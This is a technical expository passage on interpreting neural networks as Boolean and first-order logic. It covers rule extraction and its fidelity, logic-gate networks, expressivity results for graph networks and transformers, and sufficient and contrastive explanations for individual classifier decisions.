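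For the example neuron, with all eight inputs equally likely, the search can go from "A" to "2 of {A, B}" and then to "2 of {A, B, not-C}". The gain ratio, which measures how well a test separates the two classes, rises from 0.19 to 0.38 to 1, and the finished tree has a single node.

TREPAN stops splitting a branch when it can be said with high confidence that the network classifies at least 95% of the inputs there the same way, and it stops growing the tree at 15 internal nodes. In tests on four datasets, the trees had about 9 to 12 internal nodes on average, and their fidelity on test data ranged from 85.7% for promoters to 95.9% for votes in the US Congress. They were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. TREPAN uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any classifier.

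### Exact learning from queries

Queries can also produce an exact description if we add a second type of query. A membership query returns the network's output on one input. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed description matches the network on every input and, if it doesn't, returns an input on which they differ. Dana Angluin showed in 1987 how to learn finite automata, which are simple state machines, from these two types of query. Atsuyoshi Nakamura later adapted the method to OBDDs.

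Shih (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers*, describes how to apply this to BNNs, in work with Darwiche and Choi. The network can answer membership queries itself, but it cannot answer equivalence queries. For those, Shih uses a SAT solver. The network and the proposed OBDD both become clauses, and a further condition requires their outputs to differ. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Start with a very small OBDD.
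2. Ask the solver for an input on which the OBDD and the network disagree.
3. If there is one, use membership queries to find a node that merges cases which need different treatment, split it, and return to step 2.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, stop. The OBDD is exact.

For instance, an OBDD for the example neuron might send both values of A to the same node. This is wrong because the neuron rejects the input 011 but accepts 111, so the two values of A need separate nodes.

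Learning an OBDD with n nodes over m variables takes n equivalence queries and about 6n² + n log m membership queries. The example neuron's diagram has four nodes, so learning it would take about 100 queries, far more than the eight needed to fill in its truth table. The method saves queries when a small diagram describes a huge number of inputs.

Shih used the method to describe how networks classify all images that differ from a given one by at most a few pixels, with a limit of one hour per diagram. For a BNN with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, the diagram covering the 704 million images within seven pixels of a handwritten 0 had 2,202 nodes and took 36 minutes to build. For a convolutional network with 256 inputs and step activations, a diagram covering 378 billion images had 1,469 nodes and took under eight minutes. Regions around a drawing of a smile, which neither network had learned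 to classify, were harder to describe. The BNN's diagram had 6,048 nodes at a distance of only four pixels.

### Extraction results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods extract rules from much larger models, though most are still approximate. *J-Miner* (2026) derives rules from language models fine-tuned to classify text. With only 16 variables read from the models' internal layers, the rules reached at least 90% fidelity on unseen texts in three of six tasks: spam messages, formality and toxicity. The rules for film reviews needed 32 variables to reach 90.2%, and those for a sentiment task stayed below 85% with 16 variables.

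Some of the highest fidelity figures come from simpler models. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from simplified graph networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. On the PubMed dataset, its 31 rules had a fidelity of 99.9%, compared with 69.7% for the 153 rules produced by an earlier method. On Cora, another citation dataset, its 77 rules reached 90.7%. It helps that these networks have no nonlinear hidden layers.

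Studies that report only accuracy leave fidelity uncertain. In one configuration of *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), the network was 96.3% accurate and the extracted rules were 94% accurate. The two could disagree on between 2.3% of inputs, if the rules repeat all the network's mistakes, and 9.7%, if the two are never wrong on the same input.

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), researchers trained networks on random Boolean formulas and then tried to recover each formula from the first layer's weights. Inputs that belonged together in the formula had similar patterns of weights. With enough training data, the method almost always recovered the whole formula. However, the researchers knew in advance that the formula consisted of pairs of inputs, and this kind of structure isn't known in advance for a network trained on real data such as loan applications.

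### An exception that random tests miss

An extracted rule with 99.9999% fidelity can still miss a serious exception. A network with 23 yes/no inputs, including A, B and C, might normally accept if at least two of A, B and not-C are true, but give the opposite answer whenever the other 20 inputs match one particular pattern. If an extraction method returns only the simple rule, that rule is wrong on 8 of the 8,388,608 possible input combinations, or one in 1,048,576.

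Suppose we compare the rule with the network on 10,000 uniformly random inputs. The probability that all of them miss the exception is

(1 − 1/1,048,576)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

It takes about 727,000 tests to have an even chance of finding the exception, and about 3.1 million for a 95% chance. If 10,000 tests find no disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate on uniform inputs is below about 0.03%.

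The exception may be far more common in practice. The 20 bits might represent rare events, such as types of fraud, and the pattern might be that none of them has occurred. Almost every real applicant would then trigger the exception, and the rule's fidelity on data would be close to zero. Or the bits might encode a reference number that applicants choose themselves, so anyone who knows the pattern could reverse the decision.

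TREPAN would probably miss a one-in-a-million exception, because it closes a branch once 95% of the answers there are the same. The M-of-N algorithm might detect the relevant weights but would remove them if no training example needed them. With an equivalence query, the solver uses the network's weights to search for a disagreement, so finding the exception does not depend on luck. The exact OBDD is also small if it tests the 20 bits first. It needs 20 nodes for the pattern, four for the rule and four for its opposite, so fewer than 5,000 membership queries suffice. For a large network, though, the solver may not finish.

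Real networks have rare exceptions too. Shih's exact diagram showed that the convolutional network misclassified about 20 million of the 378 billion images near the handwritten 0, or 0.005%. A random sample of 10,000 images from this region would have a 58% chance of containing none of them.

### Training a network of logic gates

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) calls the fidelity gap of older extraction methods irreducible and proposes networks that can be read directly as formulas in a logic with more than two truth values. Exact learning can close the gap after training, but only for small networks or small regions. Logic-gate networks avoid the gap in ordinary two-valued logic because the finished network is a Boolean circuit.

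Petersen and colleagues introduced the trainable version in 2022. Each neuron has two inputs and computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables, such as "and", "or" or "exclusive or". The example function needs only four such gates: "A or B", "(A or B) and not-C", "A and B", and an "or" that joins the second and third.

Standard training adjusts numbers in small steps, which is impossible with gates that accept only 0 and 1 and with a choice among 16 separate options. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains how the design solves both problems. First, each gate becomes a smooth function that also accepts values between 0 and 1. For example, "a and b" becomes the product ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. Second, each neuron computes a weighted mixture of all 16 functions during training. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) gives the formula

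output = p₁f₁(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b),

where f₁ to f₁₆ are the smooth gates and the shares p₁ to p₁₆ are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the shares. Afterwards, each neuron keeps only the gate with the largest share.

This last step can change the network's answers. If a neuron is 60% "and" and 40% "or", the inputs 1 and 0 give 0.4 during training but 0 afterwards. Such differences can add up over many layers. Researchers call this the discretization gap, and papers such as *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) explore better ways to choose the final gates. The gap affects accuracy, but the circuit is still an exact description of the network people use after training.

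In the original design, the wiring between gates is random and stays fixed. *LILogic Net* (2025) learns the connections as well as the gates. Other versions arrange gates in small trees and apply each tree at many positions in an image, like the filters of a convolutional network. A tree of depth two has three gates and reads four inputs (*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, 2026). To choose among several classes, the network divides its last gates into one group per class and picks the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

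Petersen and colleagues (2024) built a circuit of fewer than 29 million gates that reached 85% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, according to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025). Ordinary networks score well over 95%. The circuit is also far too large for anyone to read, and it can be hard to query, like the wired circuits that compilation starts from. A network built from logic gates has an exact logical description, but we may still need rule extraction to understand it.

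### What the universality theorem proves

In *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal*, Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) study a related model that samples circuits at random. Its parameters set the probabilities of three choices: which inputs or negated inputs enter the circuit, which two earlier outputs each gate reads, and which of the 16 functions that gate computes.

Their first theorem, on certifiability, is that the model samples a valid Boolean circuit with probability 1 whatever its parameters are, so every gate has a truth value. The circuit may still compute the wrong function, and it usually does if the model is untrained.

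By the universality theorem, the model's parameters can be set for any Boolean function so that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the model draws a circuit that is correct on all inputs. The proof starts from the row-by-row formula for the function's truth table and arranges it as a tree of two-input gates. It then raises the probability of each required choice until the chance of any wrong choice in the tree is small enough.

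The tree can be very large. For three inputs, the construction uses 31 gates, although four are enough for the example function. For 20 inputs, it uses about 34 million. The tree is much smaller if only a few inputs affect the output. If only ten of 1,024 inputs do, 16,383 gates are enough. In general, if the number of relevant inputs is at most the logarithm of the total number of inputs, n, the circuit needs on the order of n log n gates. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

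Li and colleagues tested this by training models on complete truth tables and counting a function as learned only if every row was correct. Their model learned 97.1% of the functions, while ordinary ReLU networks learned 98.7% to 99.9%, depending on size. Since the models saw every row during training, the test doesn't measure how well they handle unseen inputs. The researchers computed the score from the trained model's outputs, cut off at 0.5, and read off a single circuit only afterwards.

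The choice of smooth gates made a large difference. In a separate comparison, the product form got 95.5% of the rows right but only 56.9% of the functions, while a version based on bell-shaped curves got 99.1% of the rows and 87.2% of the functions right. Most rows can therefore be correct while many functions are wrong, just as a rule can have high fidelity and still be wrong.

Only about 10% of the first-layer neurons in the ReLU networks, and about 20% of all hidden neurons, took at most two values over the whole truth table. Li and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that such networks reason logically. But these networks got more functions exactly right, so the low percentages are better evidence that their inner workings are hard to read as logic. With suitable weights, ReLUs can also behave like gates. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed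 Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) builds an "and" of L literals from two ReLUs. If s literals are true, ReLU(s − L + 1) − ReLU(s − L) is 1 when s equals L and 0 when s is smaller.

### Keeping the network or replacing it

Rule extraction lets us keep a working network of any architecture, but unless we prove that the rule is equivalent to the network, the two may disagree on some inputs. A logic-gate network removes this risk because the circuit itself computes the outputs. However, this type of model is restricted and may be less accurate.

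*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a logic network to imitate an ordinary neural network. The resulting circuit describes the logic network exactly but the original only approximately. If the original stays in use, the circuit's fidelity to it still has to be measured, as with any other extracted rule.

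## What a Boolean reading cannot express

A network with a fixed number of yes/no inputs and a yes/no output always has an exact formula for its behaviour, because the row-by-row recipe turns any truth table into a formula. But the formula may be too long to use, and it covers only the yes/no version of the data, for one number of inputs. It also doesn't show how the network computes its outputs.

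*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven kinds of classifier, including decision trees, BNNs and formulas that join conjunctions with "or". Each kind can represent every Boolean function, but they differ in how quickly we can answer questions about them, such as how many inputs a classifier accepts. Decision trees allow fast answers to all nine questions in the comparison, while the other six kinds allow fast answers to none of them unless problems such as SAT can also be solved quickly.

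### How long a formula can get

To describe a neuron that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are 1, rule extraction needs 184,756 rules, one for each group of ten inputs. These rules are the neuron's prime implicants, the smallest conjunctions of literals that guarantee output 1.

The neuron cannot be written as a shorter formula of conjunctions joined by "or". Any conjunction that is true when exactly ten inputs are 1 must contain all ten of those variables. If one were missing, switching that input to 0 would leave the conjunction true with only nine 1s, where the neuron does not fire. Each of the 184,756 inputs with exactly ten 1s therefore needs its own conjunction.

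An OBDD for the same function only has to track how many of the variables tested so far are true. By the grid rule for "at least k of n", it has 10 rows and 11 columns, or 110 nodes. A decision tree also tests variables one at a time, but it cannot merge paths that lead to the same count, so it needs 352,716 leaves. The questions that are easy for decision trees are easy relative to the size of the tree, which helps little when the tree is this large.

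| Description of "at least 10 of 20" | Size |
|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 weights and a threshold |
| OBDD | 110 nodes |
| Conjunctions joined by "or" | 184,756 conjunctions of ten literals |
| Decision tree | 352,716 leaves |
| Truth table | 1,048,576 rows |

A decision diagram can be much larger than the formula it represents. The formula "(x1 and y1) or (x2 and y2) or … or (x10 and y10)" has 20 literals. Its OBDD has 20 nodes if it tests each x just before its partner y, but 2,046 if it tests all the x variables first, because it then needs a separate path for each combination of their values.

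### Most functions have no short description

A cleverer notation cannot make every function short, because there are too few short descriptions to go round. Claude Shannon made this argument for switching circuits in 1949. For 20 inputs, there are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions. In a circuit of s two-input gates, each gate has one of 16 types and takes its two inputs from the 20 variables or from other gates. This gives at most 16(s + 20)² options per gate, and at most

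(16(s + 20)²)^s

circuits. For s = 30,000, that is about 2^1,012,000. Fewer than one function in 2^36,000 therefore has a circuit of 30,000 gates or fewer. For 100 inputs, the same calculation shows that almost all functions need more than 10^27 gates.

The argument also applies to networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has at most 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. There are far more Boolean functions of 100 inputs, 2^(2^100) in total. No network that we could store can compute a typical one, whose truth table looks like a long series of coin tosses. Every function that a storable network computes has a fairly compact description, because the list of weights describes it.

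### A bias towards simple functions

Networks also seem to favour simple functions among those they can compute. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs and fires when their weighted sum is above zero, and each of its random weights is equally likely to be positive or negative. With two positive weights, it accepts three inputs: 10, 01 and 11. With two negative weights, it accepts none. With one of each, it accepts one input or two, depending on which weight is larger in absolute value. The four counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely.

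Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved in 2019 that this holds for any number of inputs n. Such a neuron is equally likely to accept any number of input combinations from 0 to 2^n − 1. With 20 inputs, it has about a 1% chance of accepting fewer than 1% of the combinations. A truth table filled in by coin tosses would almost never have so few 1s, because about half of its rows would be 1.

For networks with hidden layers, the evidence comes from experiments. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis repeatedly drew random weights for a small network with seven yes/no inputs. Some functions came up again and again, though the same one would hardly ever come up twice if all of the about 3 × 10^38 functions of seven inputs were equally likely. The frequent functions had truth tables that compress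 well.

These results concern random weights, which training changes. The compiled networks give mixed evidence on what training produces. The digit network of Shi and colleagues had a compact SDD, which would be impossible for a typical function of 256 inputs, but the house-price network of Bertossi and León had a circuit with more nodes than its truth table had rows. A simple function can also have an unreadable formula, as "at least 10 of 20" does when we write it as conjunctions.

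### Confidence lost at the cut-off

A cut-off of 0.5 turns outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 alike into 1, although a lender might want to treat the two applicants differently.

We can see the loss by giving the example neuron a sigmoid output, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum minus 0.52. Its eight outputs range from 0.17 on 001 to 0.83 on 110. A cut-off of 0.5 gives the familiar function, but other cut-offs give other functions:

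| Cut-off | Accepted inputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 100, 010, 101, 110, 111 | A or (B and not-C) |
| 0.50 | 100, 010, 110, 111 | at least two of A, B and not-C |
| 0.62 | 100, 110, 111 | A and (B or not-C) |
| 0.70 | 110 | A and B and not-C |

At 0.62, a house and a clean record (010) are no longer enough, while an income and a clean record (100) still are. The formula for 0.5 treats these two applicants alike, so it does not show that the neuron gives income slightly more weight than a house.

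Logic can recover the lost information if we use several formulas, each describing the inputs whose output reaches a given cut-off. With one cut-off for each distinct output value, an input's exact output is the highest cut-off whose formula it satisfies. Eight formulas are enough for the example neuron, but a network with 100 inputs could need up to 2^100. A single formula also does not reflect some changes made in training. If an update moves an output from 0.95 to 0.55, the network becomes much less certain, but the formula stays the same.

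### Numbers coded as bits

The remark by Aravanis that any data can be recoded in binary form is correct for digital data, and it even holds for a network that somebody has already trained on numbers. A pixel's brightness x, from 0 to 255, is

x = 128b₇ + 64b₆ + … + 2b₁ + b₀,

where b₇ to b₀ are its eight bits. If a neuron multiplies x by a weight w, we can replace that connection with eight connections whose weights are 128w, 64w and so on down to w. The neuron's sum is the same for every image. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the original MNIST format, becomes 6,272 yes/no variables.

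The variables no longer have a natural meaning, though. The statement "the brightness is at least 100" becomes

b₇ or (b₆ and b₅ and (b₄ or b₃ or b₂)).

"Pixel 1 is brighter than pixel 2" involves all 16 bits of the two pixels. The number of differing bits also doesn't reflect how similar two shades look. The shades 127 and 128 look the same but differ in all eight bits (01111111 and 10000000), while 0 and 128 differ in only one. This matters for any method that measures the distance between two worlds by counting the variables on which they differ. Aravanis uses such a method, which goes back to Dalal, to decide which worlds are most plausible after a change of belief.

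A different code preserves the order of the shades. It has 255 variables per pixel, which stand for "brightness at least 1", "brightness at least 2", and so on up to 255. Neighbouring shades then differ in one variable. But only 256 of the 2^255 worlds correspond to a real brightness. The others describe impossible inputs, such as a pixel with brightness at least 200 but not at least 100.

Aravanis's digit experiment avoids these problems by shrinking the images to 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels, which reduces 6,272 bits to 100. Many different images therefore become identical, and no formula over the 100 bits can tell them apart. Similarly, the variable "steady income" in the loan example can take the same value for applicants with very different salaries. Aravanis is right that a Boolean function exists, but in practice we have to choose between many variables with little meaning and a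 few meaningful ones that lose information.

### Inputs of any length

A propositional formula has a fixed list of variables, but texts, molecules and payment networks vary in size. For example, no single formula describes all texts that consist of some a's followed by equally many b's. For length 4, the formula is "positions 1 and 2 hold a, and positions 3 and 4 hold b", but length 6 needs a different one.

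First-order logic avoids this because its variables stand for positions in a text or nodes in a graph, and its quantifiers, "there is" and "for all", range over all of them, however many there are. Two additional quantifiers are useful for describing networks. A counting quantifier means "there are at least k", and a majority quantifier means "for at least half of all positions". With the majority quantifier, one sentence can describe texts of any length that consist of a's followed by the same number of b's: at least half of the positions hold a, at least half hold b, and no b comes before an a. The example comes from *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022).

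Language models in use have a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) give the example of 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Any yes/no question about such a model's next token can therefore, in principle, be written as a propositional formula. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, and the formula has more than four million variables. A logical sentence that holds for every length could be a much better description.

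### Logics for graph networks

A graph neural network attaches a list of numbers to each node of a graph. Each layer updates every node's numbers by combining them with an aggregate of its neighbours' numbers, such as their sum. Some networks also use a readout, which aggregates over all nodes. The results about single networks in the next few paragraphs assume a fixed number of layers and exact arithmetic on real numbers.

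Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that the first-order properties these networks can express without a readout are exactly those of graded modal logic. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that quantifiers in this logic range only over the neighbours of the current node. The logic can express, for example, "this account has at least three neighbours that each have a flagged neighbour". *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) points out that the networks can also express properties that first-order logic cannot, such as whether a node has more neighbours of one kind than of another.

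With a readout, the networks can express everything in C², which is first-order logic with counting quantifiers but only two variables. *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2025) settled an open question by showing that they can also express first-order properties outside C². Its example is a strict linear order, such as a ranking without ties, in which an arrow runs from each node to every node after it. The usual definition needs three variables because it requires that if x comes before y and y before z, then x comes before z.

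Their network counts instead. In a ranking of four nodes, the nodes have 0, 1, 2 and 3 incoming arrows. The network runs as follows:

1. The first layer gives a node with n incoming arrows the number 10^n, so the four nodes get 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.
2. The second layer adds up these numbers over the nodes whose arrows lead to the current node, which gives 0, 1, 11 and 111.
3. The readout accepts if all nodes have different numbers of incoming arrows and each node with n of them has a sum of n ones.

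Powers of ten are unusual in a neural network, so this result left open whether ordinary networks can do the same. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, showed that sums and ReLUs are enough. They proved that a graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 arrows and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths. A strict linear order on three nodes therefore has three arrows and one two-step path, while a three-node cycle has three arrows and three two-step paths.

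Nobody has yet found a logic that exactly matches networks with a readout in general. Funk and Kojelis found an exact match for first-order properties when either every node has at most a fixed number of neighbours or the aggregation over neighbours counts only up to a fixed limit. The matching logic is graded modal logic with added quantifiers that count over the whole graph.

*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2023) considers families with a separate network for each graph size, where the number of layers is bounded and network size grows only polynomially. It shows that these families are exactly as expressive as a first-order logic with counting whose quantifiers range only over neighbours and which can use extra built-in relations.

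### Logics for transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process text with attention, which computes at each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that add up to 1. What a transformer can express depends strongly on its precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. If attention spreads evenly over n positions, each weight is 1/n, which rounds to zero when n is large enough. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that a common 16-bit format can spread attention evenly over about 10^8 positions, but an 8-bit format over only about 2,000.

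Transformers are surprisingly weak if their precision stays fixed while texts grow without limit. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that a counting logic covers everything they can do, and that this logic cannot define the set of texts made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies a logic that exactly matches transformers that look only at earlier positions and have no information about position numbers. Besides "and", "or" and "not", its only operator is "at some earlier position".

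This logic can express that a text starts with the letter a, by stating that some earlier position holds an a with nothing before it. It cannot express that a text ends with a, because that requires checking that nothing comes after the a. In experiments, transformers trained on patterns the logic can express made no errors on longer texts, while those trained on other patterns always made some.

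Small changes to a transformer's design can change the logic that matches it. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) extends the match to attention that covers only the last few positions, which can check how a text ends. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026), Jerad, Svete and colleagues studied rotary position embeddings, which most large language models use. These rotate each position's vectors by angles that depend on the position number. If the rotations repeat after a fixed number of positions, the logic gains statements such as "the position number is even", and the transformer can recognize texts of even length. The usual rotations never repeat, and the researchers found that transformers with them did not learn this pattern for longer texts.

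Theorists often let a transformer's numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the text's length, so that attention can spread over the whole text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2022 that every such transformer, with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers, has an equivalent first-order sentence with majority quantifiers. The theorem holds in one direction only, and they expect many such sentences to have no equivalent transformer. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list transformers as equivalent to this logic, which goes further than the theorem. They also list graph networks with a readout as equivalent to two-variable counting logic, which Hauke and Wałęga's result contradicts.

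Padding, or adding blank tokens to the input as extra working space, allows an exact match between transformers and a logic. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved this for attention that averages only over the highest-scoring positions, using a logic with majority quantifiers over pairs of positions. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that precision and depth affect what padded transformers can express, while the type of attention and the number of values per token make little difference. With a fixed number of layers and constant precision, padded transformers match fixed-depth circuits with "and", "or" and "not" gates. With growing precision, they match circuits that also have majority gates.

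| Precision | Other assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | softmax attention to earlier positions, no position numbers | exact match: logic with "at some earlier position" (Li and Cotterell) |
| fixed | the same, with repeating rotary positions | exact match: the same logic with remainders of position numbers (Jerad and colleagues) |
| logarithmic | softmax attention | one direction: every transformer has a sentence with majority quantifiers (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) |
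| logarithmic | averaging attention, padding | exact match: majority quantifiers over pairs (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) |

All four rows assume a fixed number of layers and a single pass through the network. Language models often write out intermediate steps and read them again, which adds computation. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the upper limit stays the same if the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, transformers with averaging attention and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Theorists believe that these problems go well beyond what first-order logic with majority quantifiers can express.

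None of these theorems guarantees a short sentence, so a sentence equivalent to a large language model could be as hard to read as the model's weights.

### Same truth table, different mechanism

Even a short, exact formula does not identify the mechanism inside a network. The following two step-activation networks both compute the example function:

- The pair network has three hidden neurons, for "A and B", "A and not-C" and "B and not-C". Its output neuron fires if any of them does.
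- The counting network has two hidden neurons, for "A or B" and "A and B". Its output neuron adds their outputs, subtracts C and fires if the result is at least 1.

Switching off a hidden neuron reveals a difference between the networks that their shared truth table does not show. The pair network always stops accepting exactly one of its four accepted inputs. If we switch off "A or B" in the counting network, it loses three and accepts only 110.

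Two networks with the same function can also respond differently to further training. Take the example neuron and its whole-number version, which fires when A + B − C ≥ 1. Suppose an update lowers both thresholds by 0.45. The example neuron's threshold falls to 0.07, so it now accepts 101, where its sum is 0.10. The whole-number neuron's threshold falls to 0.55, but its function stays the same because its sums are whole numbers. Even before the update, the two disagree on some inputs between 0 and 1. If A is 0.6 and B and C are 0, the example neuron fires and the whole-number one doesn't.

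Trained networks show such differences too. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. Some networks placed the numbers on a circle and in effect added their angles. Others averaged the two points on the circle and computed the answer from the average's position. Both methods solve the task, so correct answers alone are not enough to tell which one a network uses.

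If we look for the mechanism by assigning logical meanings to the hidden neurons, we need to restrict how we assign them. Without restrictions, d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn, any network represents any body of knowledge. Switching off a neuron, as in the example above, is one way to test a proposed meaning.

### Functions that one neuron cannot compute

A truth table can still rule out some mechanisms. A single neuron with three inputs can compute only 104 of the 256 Boolean functions of those inputs, and "exclusive or" is the best-known of the 152 it cannot compute. If the eight possible inputs are the corners of a cube, the neuron's threshold cuts the cube with a plane, and the neuron accepts the corners on one side. It therefore cannot compute a function if no plane separates the corners to accept from the rest.

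No neuron can accept only 000 and 111, which are opposite corners of the cube. If one did, its weighted sums on these two inputs would each be at least the threshold t, so their total would be at least 2t. The sums on 100 and 011 have the same total, because each weight occurs exactly once in either pair. But the neuron rejects both 100 and 011, so this total must be less than 2t, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out two corners diagonally across a face. If a neuron accepts exactly two inputs, they must therefore share an edge of the cube, which leaves 12 of the 28 possible pairs.

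| Accepted inputs | All functions | Functions of one neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 or 6 | 56 | 24 |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 48 |
| 4 | 70 | 14 |
| Total | 256 | 104 |

Of the 14 functions that accept four inputs, six accept one face of the cube and so depend on a single variable. The other eight accept a corner and its three neighbours, and each is an "at least two of three" rule for some choice of literals. The example neuron is one of these eight, with 110 as the central corner. "Exclusive or" of A and B also accepts four inputs (100, 101, 010 and 011), but they form two separate edges, and no plane can cut them off from the other four.

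The share of functions that one neuron can compute falls quickly as inputs are added, from 14 of 16 for two inputs to 1,882 of 65,536 for four and 94,572 of more than four billion for five. A step-activation network needs at least one hidden neuron to compute any of the other functions.

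## Explaining a single decision

A lender that uses a neural network to refuse a loan can explain the refusal in two ways by reading the network as a logical formula. One explanation is a set of facts about the applicant that were enough for the decision, and the other is a set of facts whose change would reverse it. Both are more useful to the applicant than a list of weights, which cannot justify the refusal. Both also depend only on the network's outputs, so networks with the same truth table give the same explanations even if their mechanisms differ.

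### What was enough, and what would change the outcome

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Minimal means we cannot drop any value from the set without losing the guarantee. Shih and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as the PI-explanation (PI for prime implicant), and many papers call it an abductive explanation. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that we can change to flip the decision while the others stay the same.

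The example neuron accepts input 111, which represents an applicant with a steady income, a house and an earlier default. If we fix A and B at 1, the neuron accepts both possible inputs, 111 and 110. If we fix only A and C, B can become 0, and the neuron rejects 101. If we fix only B and C, A can become 0, and the neuron rejects 011. The only sufficient reason is therefore "A and B". The two rejected inputs also show that changing A alone or B alone flips the decision, so A and B are each a contrastive reason, while C is not.

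Input 110 has no default, so A, B and not-C are all true. Any two of them are enough for acceptance, which gives three sufficient reasons. Flipping the decision requires changing at least two of the inputs, and any two will do.

| Input | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | accept | {A = 1, B = 1} | {A}, {B} |
| 110 | accept | {A = 1, B = 1}, {A = 1, C = 0}, {B = 1, C = 0} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |
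| 101 | reject | {B = 0, C = 1} | {B}, {C} |

The last row shows an applicant who was refused despite having an income. The lack of a house and the earlier default were enough to rule out approval. Either a house or a clean record would have led to approval.

Features with more than two values complicate these explanations. In an example from Darwiche, a decision tree diagnoses a disease in a patient who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A. Weight and blood type together form one contrastive reason, but only three of the six ways to change both flip the diagnosis. For instance, it flips if the patient is underweight with type O, but not if the patient is underweight with type AB. One sufficient reason is "diabetes and blood type A", but "diabetes and blood type A or B" is also sufficient and tells us more about the classifier. Darwiche therefore recommends reasons that can mention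 several values of a feature. With yes/no features, these are the same as reasons that mention only one value.

### Each family determines the other

If we fix a set S of features and let the rest vary, S guarantees the decision exactly when the free features contain no contrastive reason. This means that S shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason, that is, S is a hitting set of the contrastive reasons. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets.

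Conversely, changing the features in a set can flip the decision exactly when the features outside the set do not guarantee the decision, so the set must contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason.

For input 111, the contrastive reasons are {A} and {B}. The smallest set that shares a feature with each of them is {A, B}, the only sufficient reason. Conversely, the smallest sets that share a feature with {A, B} are {A} and {B}. For input 110, the sufficient reasons and the contrastive reasons are the same three pairs of features, because any two features are enough to share one with every pair, while a single feature misses one of the pairs.

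A single decision can have very many sufficient and contrastive reasons. When all 20 inputs to the "at least 10 of 20" neuron are 1, each of its 184,756 prime implicants is a sufficient reason. There are also 167,960 contrastive reasons, one for each set of 11 inputs, because at least 11 inputs must change to flip the decision.

Darwiche derives both families from a single formula, the complete reason. This is the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the input's own feature values, joined by "and" and "or". For 111, it is "A and B". The prime implicants of the complete reason are the sufficient reasons, and its prime implicates, the strongest "or" statements that follow from it, give the contrastive reasons. For 110, the prime implicates are "A or B", "A or not-C" and "B or not-C", and reversing the decision requires making one of them false. If we have an OBDD of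 the classifier, we can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the diagram's size, but listing all the sufficient and contrastive reasons may take far too long.

### Freeing one feature at a time

Most people want one reason rather than all of them. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe the standard algorithm, which Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied to neural networks in 2019:

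1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether the free features can take values that change the decision.
3. If they can, fix the feature again and keep it. If they cannot, leave it free.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every feature has had one turn.

Besides the network's own constraints, the solver receives the fixed values and the condition that the decision differs from the original one.

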